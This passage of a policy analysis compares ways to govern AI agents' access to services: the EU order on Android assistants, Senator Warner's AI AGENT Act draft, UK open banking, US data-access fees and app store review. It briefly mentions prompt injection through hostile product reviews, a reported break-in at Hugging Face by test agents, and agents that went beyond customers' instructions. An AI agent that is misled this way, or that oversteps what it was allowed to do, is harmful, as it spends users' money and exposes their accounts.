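The Commission gave Apple much less discretion than it has now given Google. According to the Wolters Kluwer analysis, it held that a gatekeeper may not choose which third parties benefit from Article 6(7), and that lawmakers had considered cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for restricting access but had accepted only integrity. Apple could not use a lack of trust as a reason to turn companies away, because nobody outside Apple could verify whether it trusted them. Yet Google may now ask whether a developer keeps up with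 new AI vulnerabilities and has procedures for handling them, which comes close to asking whether Google trusts the developer.

The most likely explanation is that the Commission considers AI assistants more dangerous than headphones. It would be right to think so, because a misled assistant can send messages and spend money in several apps before its user looks at the screen. That danger justifies a stricter test, but it doesn't determine who should administer it. The Commission's earlier point about verification also matters more as the test gets harder to pass.

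Apple's compliance has been mixed. Late in 2025 it began testing the new pairing and notification features with other device makers. It also delayed or withheld some of its own new products in the EU and blamed the DMA. Live translation through AirPods reached European users about three months late, and iPhone Mirroring, which shows a phone's screen on a Mac, was not offered there when it launched elsewhere. Apple challenged the decision before the EU's General Court in mid-2025.

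Google has now appealed to the same court. *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (Sood, 2026) reported the appeal on 29 September, and Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* says Google objects to weaker privacy safeguards and new security risks. An appeal does not automatically suspend an order. Google has asked for the companion order on sharing search data to be suspended, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). A ruling on the meaning of "integrity" in either company's case would affect the other.

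Daring Fireball expects the Android order to fail for commercial reasons. Apple built a complex system to let other companies' browser engines run on iPhones in the EU, as the DMA required, but no company has released such an engine. The makers of AI assistants might likewise decide that features available only on Android, and only in the EU, are not worth the work. Or Google might equalize the assistants by removing Gemini's special access. The browser comparison is instructive but imperfect, because most users would notice little difference with a new engine, whereas an assistant that can book a taxi is plainly better than one that can only suggest it.

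### What the Commission would have to monitor

Google will build the features, write the tests and run the system that passes each request to an app. It is already adding to the controls on agents. Android Authority found a page in a test version of Android 17 that is meant to list the agents that can act within a user's apps. The page would be useful, but Google would decide what it shows and how alarming it looks, and could present Gemini more favorably than rival agents.

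Google must report regularly to the Commission for about two years. The Wolters Kluwer analysis casts doubt on whether this will be enough. It uses a distinction by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz between "police patrols", in which a regulator looks for violations itself, and "fire alarms", in which affected outsiders report problems. Relying on outsiders takes fewer resources and covers more of the company's conduct, but they need information to spot problems. The Commission has made fewer reports public and specified fewer APIs, so it will have to do more of the inspecting itself.

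Some of that work is simple. The Commission could ask Gemini and a certified competitor to book the same taxi on the same phone a few hundred times, and compare how long each takes, how often it fails and how many consent screens the user sees. It would need to repeat the test after each major Android update, because a small, unannounced change can slow a competitor down. It could also publish how many assistants applied for certification, how long they waited and why Google or a certifier refused them.

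Security decisions are harder to check. The Commission would need engineers who can judge whether Google applies "adequately hardened" to competitors as it does to Gemini, and the simplest way to check this is to put Gemini through the same assessment. The Commission would also need to see Google's evidence within days of a suspension, because a competitor that wins its appeal six months later may already have lost its users to Gemini. The regular reports are due to end around July 2028, just before the last wake-word features arrive, but Google will have reasons to favour Gemini for much longer.

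## The American bill to register agents and guarantee them access

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, has proposed a law that would open every large consumer service in the United States to its users' agents, whereas the European order covers one company's operating system. *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation* (2026), from his office, warns that without clear rules, dominant platforms could shut out competing agents or steer people towards their own products.

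Warner published a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051, the AI AGENT Act. The Congressional Record (2026) lists no other sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Senate commerce committee, where it is still pending. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so it will almost certainly need to be reintroduced.

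The draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) and the bill introduced in July are both 25 pages long. Warner had asked for comments on the draft, but only 22 days separated the two versions. A summary of the introduced bill by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) matches the draft on the right to appoint an agent, registration, the agent's duties and certification. The firm also names standards groups whose work the government might use, including the Internet Engineering Task Force, which the draft does not mention.

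### What a user could demand

Suppose the draft bill were law and the traveller wanted a start-up's agent to buy her suitcase on Amazon. She could appoint it as her "custodial user agent", and Amazon would have to maintain an interface that let the agent shop and change her account settings "on the same terms as a user". The agent would get no greater access than she has, so if Amazon limited customers to two suitcases each, it could not buy her three.

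The duty applies to any product or service with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in at least one month of the past year. The draft counts each product separately, so a large company's smaller services could stay closed to agents. It lists AI services among the businesses it covers, so ChatGPT might have to admit other companies' agents. The draft doesn't define "customer", so the owner of a free service could argue that its users are not customers.

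Amazon would have to offer access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. If its own agent could complete a purchase, Amazon would have to give outside agents a "functionally equivalent" way to do so. Amazon also could not change the interface with the purpose or "substantial effect" of unreasonably undermining outside agents. The effect test would be more useful to a start-up, which could measure a slower checkout but would rarely have proof that Amazon intended it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects disputes over what counts as equivalent.

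Agents can be expensive to serve. *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, from Senator Mark Warner's office, gives the example of an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour. Amazon could set reasonable limits on traffic and charge for use beyond them, as long as the fee was proportional to the "cost, complexity, and risk" of providing access. That list leaves out revenue lost when agents ignore advertising, but it includes risk, and Amazon would make the first estimate of that risk. A provider could ask the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, to review the fee.

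### Registration

The start-up would have to register with the FTC before its agent used the interface. The FTC could let providers register by self-attestation, which means declaring that they meet the rules. The FTC or a recognised certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration.

The draft leaves unclear whether the agent could operate during those 180 days. If so, it might handle people's accounts for six months with only its maker's assurances. Otherwise, a start-up might have to survive six months without its main product, which is hard to reconcile with the "swift enough" process that Warner promised in his press release.

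Senator Mark Warner's office defends registration by pointing to "This Is Your Digital Life", the quiz app behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data. Self-attestation alone would have been a weak defence against that app, because a company planning to misuse data can lie on the form, though the FTC could then have punished the false statement.

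Registration also applies only to agents that come through the official interface. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser and act as the user, as Perplexity's does on Amazon. The provider of such an agent could argue that the bill's duties do not apply to it, since the draft defines a custodial user agent as one that acts in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". The official interface would therefore have to be good enough for providers to prefer it despite the extra obligations.

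### A duty of loyalty

Those obligations resemble those a lawyer or trustee owes a client. The agent may not benefit at the user's expense, cause her reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against her directions or reasonable expectations. It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. It may use her data only as far as the service requires, and never for advertising, profiling or sale. If it passes her authority to another company's agent, it needs her specific permission, and the second agent owes her the same duties.

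The user cannot waive any of this. The rule is sensible, because otherwise every provider would put a waiver in its terms of service and nearly everyone would accept it.

The agent must also keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user when she asks. The bill would make this a legal requirement, whereas a consumer group would struggle to persuade the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol to require it. But the draft does not make Amazon show the user its own logs, so in a dispute over the wrong suitcase she would have only her provider's account of what happened.

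*Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) explains that the duties would also bind the platforms' own assistants. If a customer shopped through Alexa, Amazon would have to ensure that Alexa served her interests and not Amazon's. That goes further than the European order, which requires Google to treat other assistants as well as it treats Gemini but doesn't require Gemini to be loyal to anyone.

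It is hard to verify that an agent is loyal to its user. Warner's office would let providers earn money from user fees, advertising that doesn't depend on profiling, and affiliate links, which pay a commission on each sale, provided they don't put the commission ahead of the user. Suppose two similar suitcases each cost $90 and the agent picks the one that pays the agent's provider an 8% commission. The traveller could prove little or no loss. Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, adds that people weigh price and quality against considerations such as status and ethics, and an agent may have to guess at the balance. An honest wrong guess can look just like self-preferencing.

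A regulator could learn more from many purchases than from one. It could have the agent shop for the same few hundred items with commissions on and then off, and compare its choices. The draft directs the FTC to assess compliance regularly, which would allow such tests but does not require them.

### How a platform could refuse an agent

The draft lets a platform refuse an agent if its provider has not registered, if the agent "repeatedly" facilitates fraud or malicious activity, or if its user has withdrawn consent. Few people would object to these grounds. The harder cases would come under a separate provision on security standards that the platform itself writes.

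Suppose the start-up has registered, and Amazon decides that the start-up's agent is too easily misled by hostile product reviews. Amazon would refuse the agent access as follows.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Write privacy and security standards and file them with the FTC | Amazon | None |
| Publish the standards | FTC | None |
| Refuse the agent, report the basis to the FTC and explain it to the start-up | Amazon | None |
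| Fix the agent and show that it meets the standards | Start-up | 14 days |
| Appeal to the FTC | Start-up | None |
| Decide the appeal | FTC | None |

The procedure's only time limit, 14 days, appears in square brackets because the drafters had not settled the figure.

Amazon's standards must follow industry best practice and go no further than reasonably necessary to address a threat to its platform or users' data. Amazon can apply them without the FTC's prior approval. Nothing in the draft requires Amazon to accept an agent that fails these standards, even if the agent is certified.

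On appeal, the FTC may order access if it finds the refusal "arbitrary, capricious, or not supported by the information submitted" by Amazon. American courts review government agencies' decisions under a similar test, which allows a decision to stand if it had a rational basis, even if the reviewer would have decided differently. Such deference is easier to justify for an agency with expertise and no commercial stake in the result than for Amazon, which has the expertise but also has its own agent to promote. Amazon could defend a standard stricter than the danger warrants, as long as it gave a plausible reason and applied the standard consistently.

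The start-up could instead complain that the standard itself breaks the law because it is not reasonably necessary. That complaint would probably take longer to resolve, but it would be stronger because the FTC would have to decide whether the standard was necessary, not just whether Amazon had been rational.

Delay harms the start-up because Amazon may keep the agent out while the start-up repairs it, and the draft provides no temporary access during an appeal. If the FTC took six months to decide, customers would spend that time getting used to Amazon's agent. Automatic admission after a deadline would be risky, though, because some refused agents will be dangerous. A compromise would be to let the agent search and compare products during the appeal but not buy anything.

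Even so, this is much better than the current situation, where Amazon can block Meta's Muse without showing anyone its evidence. The FTC would have to publish the refusal reports, with personal and commercially sensitive details removed, so anyone could see if Amazon had refused forty agents for vague reasons and admitted none.

### Who pays the certifiers

The bill, like the compromise in *Delegation Rights*, relies on certification, so the certifiers' independence matters. The FTC could recognise private bodies that publish standards at least as strict as the bill's duties and periodically check agents against them. A certificate would create a rebuttable presumption that the agent complies, so anyone who accused the provider of disloyalty would first have to rebut the certifier's finding.

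Under the draft, the FTC may not recognise a body that any single agent provider or large platform owns or controls, or that gets most of its revenue from one of them. This stops a company from certifying itself through a subsidiary, but it doesn't stop several companies from setting up a certifier together. If the five largest agent providers each supplied a fifth of a certifier's budget, it would pass the test while depending entirely on the firms it assessed. A single company could supply as much as 49% without breaching the revenue limit. At the Agentic AI Foundation's listed prices, each Platinum member pays only about 5% of the combined Platinum and Gold dues, so a certifier with similar funding would qualify easily.

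Industry funding would not necessarily make a certifier lenient, because smaller agent providers might also sit on its board and object to favours for the largest. But all providers have an interest in cheap, predictable assessments, and established ones benefit from requirements that newcomers can't afford, while users share neither interest. If the FTC recognised several certifiers, providers could choose the most lenient.

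The test would be stronger if it capped the share of a certifier's revenue that comes from the industry as a whole, though someone outside the industry would then have to cover the rest. Alternatively, providers could pay into a common fund and the FTC could assign each one a certifier, so that no certifier would have to please a company to keep it as a client.

### Whether the FTC could do the job

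The FTC would have to write rules on registration, authentication and revocation, and evaluate every provider or find a certifier to do it. It would also hear appeals and complaints, review fees, and set special terms for sensitive sectors. The draft provides no money for any of this. Certifiers would do some of the evaluations, but they couldn't decide appeals, where a staff shortage would hurt start-ups most.

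The timetable is also tight. Platforms would have to give competing providers documentation for their interfaces within 120 days of enactment. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, would have 180 days to identify open protocols for agents or publish model standards. Platforms might therefore document one interface and then have to build another. The Model Context Protocol would be an obvious candidate, and if NIST chose it, the protocol's eight maintainers would be revising a standard with some official status.

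The FTC's authority also has a gap. Its founding statute exempts banks and generally does not reach non-profits, and the draft extends the agency's powers only to common carriers such as telephone companies. Because the draft covers personal finance, a bank with 50 million customers would have a duty to admit agents, but it is not clear that the FTC could enforce that duty.

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. Goodman thinks parts of the bill, especially registration, may assume an independence that the FTC no longer has. The worry is reasonable, because an administration that disliked an AI company could delay its registration without accusing it of anything. The draft requires Amazon to explain each refusal but lets the FTC write its own procedures for deregistering a provider. The company could go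 to court, but in the meantime the FTC's decision might keep its agent off every large platform, while a refusal by Amazon would keep it off only Amazon.

### People who run their own agents

The draft's definition of a provider includes "a user who operates a custodial user agent on the user's own behalf". Someone who runs free agent software on a computer at home would have to register with the federal government before the software could use Amazon's interface.

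The definition gives people who run their own agents the same right of access and appeal as a company. Without it, platforms could admit a few commercial agents and ignore everyone else's. The obligations make much less sense for these people. A woman who runs her own agent would owe herself a duty of loyalty that she could not waive, and would have to keep records for her own inspection and meet security standards that Amazon had probably written with companies in mind. Thousands of people like her could also create a backlog at the FTC, and the government would know who they were from the register.

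Self-attestation would ease the burden if the FTC allowed it. A better rule might exempt people who run an agent only for themselves from the duties to the user, and let the software's publisher get it certified once for everyone. Platforms would still need to recognise such an agent when it is faulty and cut it off, but they could do that with a credential for the agent, without its owner's name on a federal list.

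### Liability, missing technology and new ways in

Davis Wright Tremaine's main objection is that the bill does not settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake. The bill does not specify when an agent can commit its user to a contract, so a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" may not know whether she is bound by a booking that costs far more than she expected. It also does not specify how the user, the hotel, the platform and the provider should share a loss. Existing rules on unauthorised payments help only partly, because she did authorise the agent.

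Supporters can point to the duty of care and to a working group of the FTC and other agencies, which the draft would create to propose ways of preventing harm from fraud, misuse and honest mistakes. But the group would address harm to businesses and the government, not harm to users, and it has no deadline for its proposals. The draft lets users complain to the FTC but gives them no right to sue. When the FTC sets a fine, it must count each affected user as a separate violation, which could deter a large provider but would not compensate the users.

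Prompt injection further complicates liability. Providers know that even the most resistant models can be vulnerable to it, so the resulting harm is "reasonably foreseeable". On a literal reading, a provider could break the law whenever a hostile review manipulated its agent, however careful the provider had been. Other parts of the draft require only reasonable safeguards. The FTC would have to choose between these readings, and the strict one might make every agent unlawful. Davis Wright Tremaine also expects sellers to write product pages that influence agents, and doubts that anyone can clearly distinguish persuading an agent from interfering with it.

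Goodman objects that much of the necessary technology does not exist. The scheme needs reliable records of what an agent did and why, a reliable way for users to withdraw consent, and better security than anyone now offers. An agent's written reasoning can't be trusted to reveal its motives, and when several agents work together it may be impossible to trace a bad result to one of them. The objection is strongest on motives. The draft requires records only of actions, which software can already log, but those records won't show whether the agent chose a suitcase for its price or for the commission. Goodman does not consider the problem insurmountable, because a law can push companies to develop what it requires if the institutions behind it are capable enough. The FTC's lack of money and independence is therefore more serious.

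The third objection is that an interface platforms must open to outsiders gives attackers another way in. Davis Wright Tremaine raises it in connection with the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents, which the firm reports Warner cited when he presented the bill. Warner's office answers that checking which agents are trustworthy makes both platforms and users safer. This is somewhat persuasive, since agents already enter through browsers without identifying themselves. An official interface with verified identities would let Amazon cut off one faulty agent without blocking the others. That benefit depends on most agents using the interface, and a badly built one could expose millions of accounts at once.

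### The earlier ACCESS Act

Warner has been trying to give users this kind of representative since 2019, when he introduced the ACCESS Act. That bill would have let social media users move their data to a competing service and appoint a trusted third party to manage their privacy and account settings. The 2025 version, U.S. Senate's *S. 1634*, is also before the commerce committee.

| | ACCESS Act of 2025 | AI AGENT Act (June draft) |
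|---|---|---|
| Platforms covered | Over 100 million monthly American users, with income from user data | Over 50 million American customers or subscribers |
| Main services | Communications and social media | Shopping, social media, personal finance, AI and others |
| Moving data to a competitor | A central right | Not a separate right |
| Outside representative | A registered third party | Registered software, or the user's own |
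| Sponsors at introduction | Warner, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal | Warner |

The older bill's threshold comes from PolicyRisk's *ACCESS Act of 2025*. A version before an earlier U.S. Congress defined a "custodial third-party agent", the user's representative, as an entity that the user had authorised. The new bill keeps most of the phrase but applies it to software. A person or company that manages someone's privacy settings can explain a decision and answer for it in court. When software manages them, the provider has to answer for choices it may not have foreseen, so the new bill needs much more on duties, records and certification.

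Senator Mark Warner argues in *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026), published by his office, that Congress acted too late on social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI. The ACCESS Act is a discouraging precedent, because Congress has not passed it in seven years, even with a Republican co-sponsor, Hawley. The AI AGENT Act covers more companies and requires more of the FTC than the ACCESS Act does, and it began with no co-sponsor from either party.

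## Open banking, where regulators specified the access

Britain already requires its banks to do much of what Warner's bill would require of large consumer services. Since 2018, its biggest banks have had to let outside companies read a customer's account or start a payment from it, if the customer agrees. This arrangement, called open banking, is the closest precedent for a mediation layer that follows a regulator's rules.

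### Apps that logged in as the customer

Suppose the traveller wants a budgeting app to add up what the Lyon trip cost her. Before open banking, the app would have asked for her online banking password, stored it, logged in as her and copied the figures off the page. This practice, known as screen scraping, didn't need the bank's cooperation, so an app could offer it for almost any bank.

Password sharing is especially dangerous at a bank, because a password that lets an app read a balance may also let it move the money. The bank could not easily tell the app from the customer or from a thief, a problem that also arises when an AI agent uses a logged-in browser. The apps also stopped working whenever a bank redesigned its pages or added a login step.

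### How Britain replaced the password

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in 2016 that the older, larger banks did not have to compete hard enough for customers. Its *Retail Banking Market Investigation Order 2017* required the nine largest, including Barclays, HSBC and Lloyds, to provide access to customer accounts through a common interface. TechRepublic's *UK Open Banking Celebrates 8th Anniversary With 16M Users* (2026) dates open banking's launch to 13 January 2018.

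The budgeting app's maker now needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms. Reading accounts and starting payments require separate permissions. Once authorised, the maker can join a shared directory that banks use to check that a caller is who it claims to be and is still authorised. The traveller then approves the access at her own bank, much as she did at Google for her calendar. A token for reading her transactions cannot make a payment.

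A customer can also approve a series of payments in advance, which British banks call a variable recurring payment. According to Open Banking Limited, which maintains the standard, the customer decides who may take the money and sets limits at the start. She can view, change or cancel active permissions in her banking app. An agent that pays bills needs almost exactly this kind of permission, and the bank can enforce the limits without understanding what the agent is trying to do.

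Different organisations do the four jobs in the mediation layer. The CMA ordered the access, and Open Banking Limited writes the detailed standard. The FCA decides which companies may take part, each bank runs its own broker, and a customer with a complaint can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service. A bank therefore can't block a rival's budgeting app by declining to approve it, whereas Google could block an app that wants calendar access that way.

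### The banks paid, and a trustee decided

The CMA's order made the nine banks pay for the body that became Open Banking Limited. The banks had an interest in a slow, awkward standard, so the CMA required an independent trustee, whose appointment it approved, to decide matters the participants could not agree on. The banks supplied money and expertise but could not block the standard by withholding consent.

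This protected the standard from the banks but left the trustee with a great deal of power and too little supervision. In October 2021 an independent investigation led by Alison White criticised the body's handling of bullying complaints and conflicts of interest, and found its corporate governance inadequate. The trustee resigned, and the CMA accepted that its own oversight had fallen short. The body later added independent directors. A certifier or registry for agents could have the same problem, because being independent of the industry doesn't ensure that anyone supervises it.

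In another reform, Open Banking Limited is helping the industry design a "Future Entity", which is expected to become the main standard setter. The group in charge of the design appointed an independent chair, Ez Britton, in September 2026. An industry-led design may spread the cost beyond nine banks, but it gives the regulated firms more influence over the body that will write their obligations.

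### The European Union required access without one interface

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) took effect on the same day as the British launch, and Britain wrote it into its own law. PSD2 covers every bank that offers online payment accounts. A bank must give authorised companies access when the customer consents, and may not require a contract first, which removes its main opportunity to charge.

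But PSD2 left the choice of interface to each bank, which could build a dedicated one or adapt the website its customers used. Groups of banks wrote competing standards, including those of the multinational Berlin Group and the French company STET. Even banks that followed the same standard could implement it differently. A company offering a budgeting app across Europe had to build and maintain many connections, or pay an intermediary to do so.

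A bank could also comply in a way that discouraged customers, for instance by making them log in twice or type a long account number. European regulators spent years deciding which of these steps were unlawful obstacles. In 2023 the European Commission proposed a list of forbidden obstacles and a general duty to offer a dedicated interface, but it still did not propose a single standard. The Commission is trying to avoid similar disputes over Android by listing the features it requires.

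### What happened in Britain

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Users or connections | Over 5 million (January 2022) | 18.81 million (June 2026) |
| Payments in the month | 32.93 million (November 2025) | 40.16 million (June 2026) |
| Average availability of the banks' interfaces | 99.35% (June 2026) | 99.51% (September 2026) |
| Share of payments that were fraudulent | 0.012% (first quarter of 2025) | 0.024% (first quarter of 2026) |

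The first user figure comes from FF News' *Open Banking passes the 5 million users milestone*. The later one overstates the number of people because someone who has accounts with several brands counts as several "user connections", according to the Payments Association's *The state of open banking payments in the UK in 2026*. Open Banking Limited's staff estimate that at least one in five UK residents uses the service regularly. The count of payments is more reliable. Open Banking Limited says customers of the nine banks have made more than a billion payments since the launch.

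The average interface was available 99.51% of the time in September, which means it was down for about three and a half hours. Weighted by use, availability was 99.79%, or about an hour and a half of downtime, so the busier interfaces were more reliable. One body collects these numbers every month, so a bank whose interface keeps failing is easy to spot. European banks publish their own figures separately, which makes comparison much harder.

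Delesalle and Davey (2026) report in *Open Banking Payments & Fraud Monitor* that fraud was less frequent in open banking than in the wider payments industry in 2025, but took a larger share of the money paid. About one open banking payment in 6,000 was fraudulent, compared with one in 2,500 across the industry. Fraudsters took £3.50 of every £10,000 paid through open banking, compared with £2.60 elsewhere, and the average fraudulent payment was £785, compared with £266. Delesalle and Davey, who both work for Open Banking Limited, suggest that people use open banking more for large transfers and investments, and less for the small card purchases that bring down the industry's figure. This is plausible, but it means that neither comparison shows whether open banking is safer for the same kind of payment. Their data cover account providers that handle just over 60% of open banking payments.

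In more than two thirds of fraud cases, a criminal tricks the customer into approving the payment. The company is still authorised, the bank has verified the customer and the token is valid. Prompt injection gets past the same checks by deceiving the agent instead of the person. Recurring payments, where the customer has set limits in advance, have a much lower fraud rate (0.007%) than single immediate payments (0.026%). Some of that gap must come from what people use them for, since many recurring payments only move money between a customer's own accounts.

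Banks are trying to get more context about each payment. Open Banking Limited has piloted "transaction risk indicators", extra fields in which the company starting a payment states the payment's purpose and whether the company has a contract with the merchant. Delesalle and Davey report that these would help banks catch fraud and block fewer genuine payments. An agent provider could send a bank or a mail service similar information about who asked for an action and why, but the recipient would need a way to punish a provider that filled in the fields dishonestly.

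The monitor also gives a reason to have someone who can see across many operators. Fraud through one outside company sometimes rose at one bank and then seemed to move to another. Each bank would see only its own part. The evidence is still anecdotal, and reporting delays could produce the same pattern.

### What the mandate did and what the standard did

Britain introduced a legal duty and a common standard together, so its growth figures don't show how much each contributed. Comparing Britain with the EU and the United States helps somewhat.

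| | Enforceable duty to give access | Common interface | Who settles the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, nine largest banks | Yes | Yes | Regulators: basic access is free |
| European Union | Yes | No, several standards | Legislators: basic access is free |
| United States | Not at present | Partly, through a voluntary industry standard | Each bank, by contract |

The duty requires a bank to answer a competitor's requests and prevents it from charging for them. The standard makes access cheaper to use, since a small company can build one connection and expect it to work at nine banks with modest changes. It also makes the shared directory and the monthly comparisons practical. The EU imposed the duty but left room for costly variation in how banks met it. American banks and financial technology companies developed a shared message standard through the Financial Data Exchange, but the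 standard did not oblige any bank to accept those messages free of charge.

In Britain, the CMA required the nine banks to support recurring payments for "sweeping", which moves money between accounts that belong to the same person. Customers made 7.73 million of these payments in June 2026, nearly a fifth of all open banking payments. No order required the banks to support recurring payments to businesses, and those took years longer. Open Banking Expo's *What's in store for the UK and European ecosystem in 2026* describes speakers at an October 2025 conference still calling for faster progress. A separate company, the UK Payments Initiative, now runs recurring payments to businesses as a commercial scheme. The technology was much the same in both cases, so the delay probably came from arguments over price and liability, which the order had settled for sweeping.

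Open Banking Limited counted 88 account providers in August 2026. Even allowing for groups counted more than once, that is far more than the nine groups the order covers. The British version of PSD2 required the others to give access but let them build their own interfaces. Many seem to have found it easier to join a system that outside companies already used.

### How a fee can do the work of a refusal

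Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of 2010, gives people a right to electronic data about their own accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) did not issue a detailed rule to implement it until October 2024. *Required Rulemaking on Personal Financial Data Rights* (2024) obliged banks to share the data with the customer and any third party she authorised. A third party's access would lapse after a year unless the customer renewed it, and banks could not charge for sharing the data.

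Banks challenged the rule in a Kentucky federal court. While the case was pending, JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, told financial technology companies that it would charge them each time they accessed a customer's account, as Bloomberg Government's *US Consumer Regulator Weighs Allowing Banks to Charge Data Fees* (2025) reported. Data aggregators such as Plaid, which connect many apps to many banks, would pay most of these charges.

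Even a small fee for access can put an app out of business. Suppose, using invented prices, that the traveller's budgeting app earns $2 a month from each user and checks her account twice a day. If the bank charged two cents a request, the fees would come to $1.20 a month, or 60% of the app's income from her. The bank's own budgeting tool would pay nothing. The bank could say that access was open to all while its fees forced the app to raise its price or shut down.

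The banks have a case for charging for access. A secure interface costs money to build and run, and if access is free, customers who never use an outside app help pay for those who do. Free access also gives app developers no reason to limit their apps' requests. According to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026), JPMorgan found that only 13% of the data requests it received came from customers making transactions.

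That figure measures how much traffic happens in the background, but not how much of it is waste. A budgeting app that warns users about overdrafts has to check their balances even when they aren't using it. A bank could reduce this traffic by notifying the app when a transaction occurs, so the app wouldn't have to keep checking. If fees are still necessary, a regulator could cap them at the added cost of each request and require the bank to count the same cost against its own tools. Consumer Reports, a consumer group, wants the revised rule to keep access free.

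The same dispute could arise over the fees that the AI AGENT Act would allow, because a host platform that is no longer allowed to refuse an agent can still try to price it out.

### Where the rule and the charges stand

Under new leadership, the CFPB reopened the rule in August 2025, asking whether banks should be able to charge for data access and who counts as a customer's representative. On 29 October 2025 the Kentucky court suspended the compliance dates and barred the agency from enforcing the rule for now. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* reports that the court thought the challengers would probably succeed in showing that the CFPB had exceeded its powers. An appeal is on hold. The first compliance deadline, 1 April 2026, passed without effect.

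The CFPB sent a replacement to the White House for review in August 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) notes that such reviews should ordinarily finish within 90 days. That would have been early November, but the proposal does not appear to have been published by early December. Lawyers who follow the agency reported in June that it was considering letting banks charge for requests beyond a free allowance. The effect would depend on the size of the allowance, since 100 requests a month would cover the traveller's budgeting app, but ten would run out on the fifth day. Berry (2026), in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, reports that experts expect either the banks or the technology companies to sue, depending on the fees.

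Meanwhile, banks have been setting the terms of access by contract. JPMorgan's dispute with Plaid ended in an agreement for paid access, and PYMNTS's *Data Aggregators Push Secure Access as Rule 1033 Rewrite Looms* cites a Reuters report of similar deals with other aggregators. Large aggregators can bargain over these terms, but an app too small to negotiate has to accept whatever price its aggregator passes on.

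### From budgeting apps to agents

American banks now face the password problem again. On 13 October 2026 JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside AI agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them. *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) reports that Dimon cited security risks. *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes similar restrictions at other large banks. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* relays an Axios report that some agents had gone beyond their customers' instructions. Reuters could not immediately confirm the Axios report.

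Blocking shared passwords is reasonable, and British regulators wanted to end password sharing too. But Britain gave the apps another way to access accounts and had an outside authority decide which apps could use it. JPMorgan has said only that it won't admit "unvetted" agents, and the bank does the vetting. Section 1033 may not help much even if the CFPB revives the rule. The statute lets a customer's "agents, trustees, or representatives" request data, which might cover an AI agent's provider, but it doesn't give them the right to move money.

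Four parts of the British system transfer most easily. Someone other than the host platform decides who is admitted, customers consent on the host's own pages, hosts can automatically check a public registry, and customers can see and cancel permissions in one place. A regulator could also require large shops and mail services to publish how often their agent interfaces fail compared with their ordinary websites.

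The common interface would be much harder to copy. The nine banks under the CMA's order sold nearly the same product. Every current account has a balance, a list of transactions and a way to pay, so one standard could describe them all. Agents use shops, calendars, airlines and messaging apps, which have little in common beyond requiring a login. A regulator could standardise identity, consent and revocation across all of them, but would probably have to leave the individual actions to each industry.

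The banks and the companies that connected to them also had licences they could lose. Supervisors already knew these firms and could inspect them. The directory listed 238 outside companies in August 2026, a manageable number. Agent providers could be far more numerous, especially if people who run their own agents count, and most of the services they would use have no equivalent of the FCA.

British law is also fairly clear about who pays for an unauthorised payment. The customer's bank must normally refund her first, and can then recover the money from the payment company if that company was at fault. This rule works because an instruction like "pay this firm £40" is narrow enough to check afterwards. An agent with permission to "arrange a trip to Lyon" might choose the wrong hotel, ignore a cancellation fee and email her employer about the dates, all under one approval. A refund rule for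 agents would first need permissions specific enough to show which of those actions she had authorised.

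## App stores

The traveller's budgeting app needs the FCA's authorisation to read her bank account and Apple's approval to reach her iPhone. In most countries, Apple's App Store is the only ordinary source of iPhone apps. Apple runs the store, writes its rules, decides which apps to admit and hears developers' appeals. It also sells apps and services that compete with the developers' own. A device platform that ran the mediation layer for AI agents would be in much the same position.

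### The separate jobs inside a store

| Function | What it does | Does it require a single store? |
|---|---|---|
| Review | People and software check an app before release | No, the same reviewers could check apps sold elsewhere |
| Code signing | A cryptographic signature ties an app to a registered developer | No, the operating system checks the signature |
| Permission prompts | The phone asks the user before an app can use the camera or location | No, the operating system shows them |
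| Payment | The store charges the customer and keeps a commission | No, but a single store makes the commission easy to collect |
| Ranking | The store decides which apps people see first | No, each store could rank its own apps |
| Removal | The store delists an app, or the platform cancels its developer's certificate | No, a cancelled certificate works wherever the app came from |

Epic Games, which makes Fortnite and runs its own game store, sued both Apple and Google in 2020 over their control of these functions. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard the Apple case without a jury in 2021. The evidence showed that much of an iPhone's protection comes from the operating system, which confines each app to what the user has allowed. Review is the main protection the store itself adds.

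### What review catches

Apple's *Appendix to Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Mandate* (2026) reproduces the main rulings in the case, including a description of how Apple's human reviewers check that an app matches its description and that the permissions it requests make sense. They might let a social media app use the camera, for example, but reject a noughts-and-crosses game that asks for the camera and health data. A permission prompt offers less protection here, because a user who trusts the game may agree.

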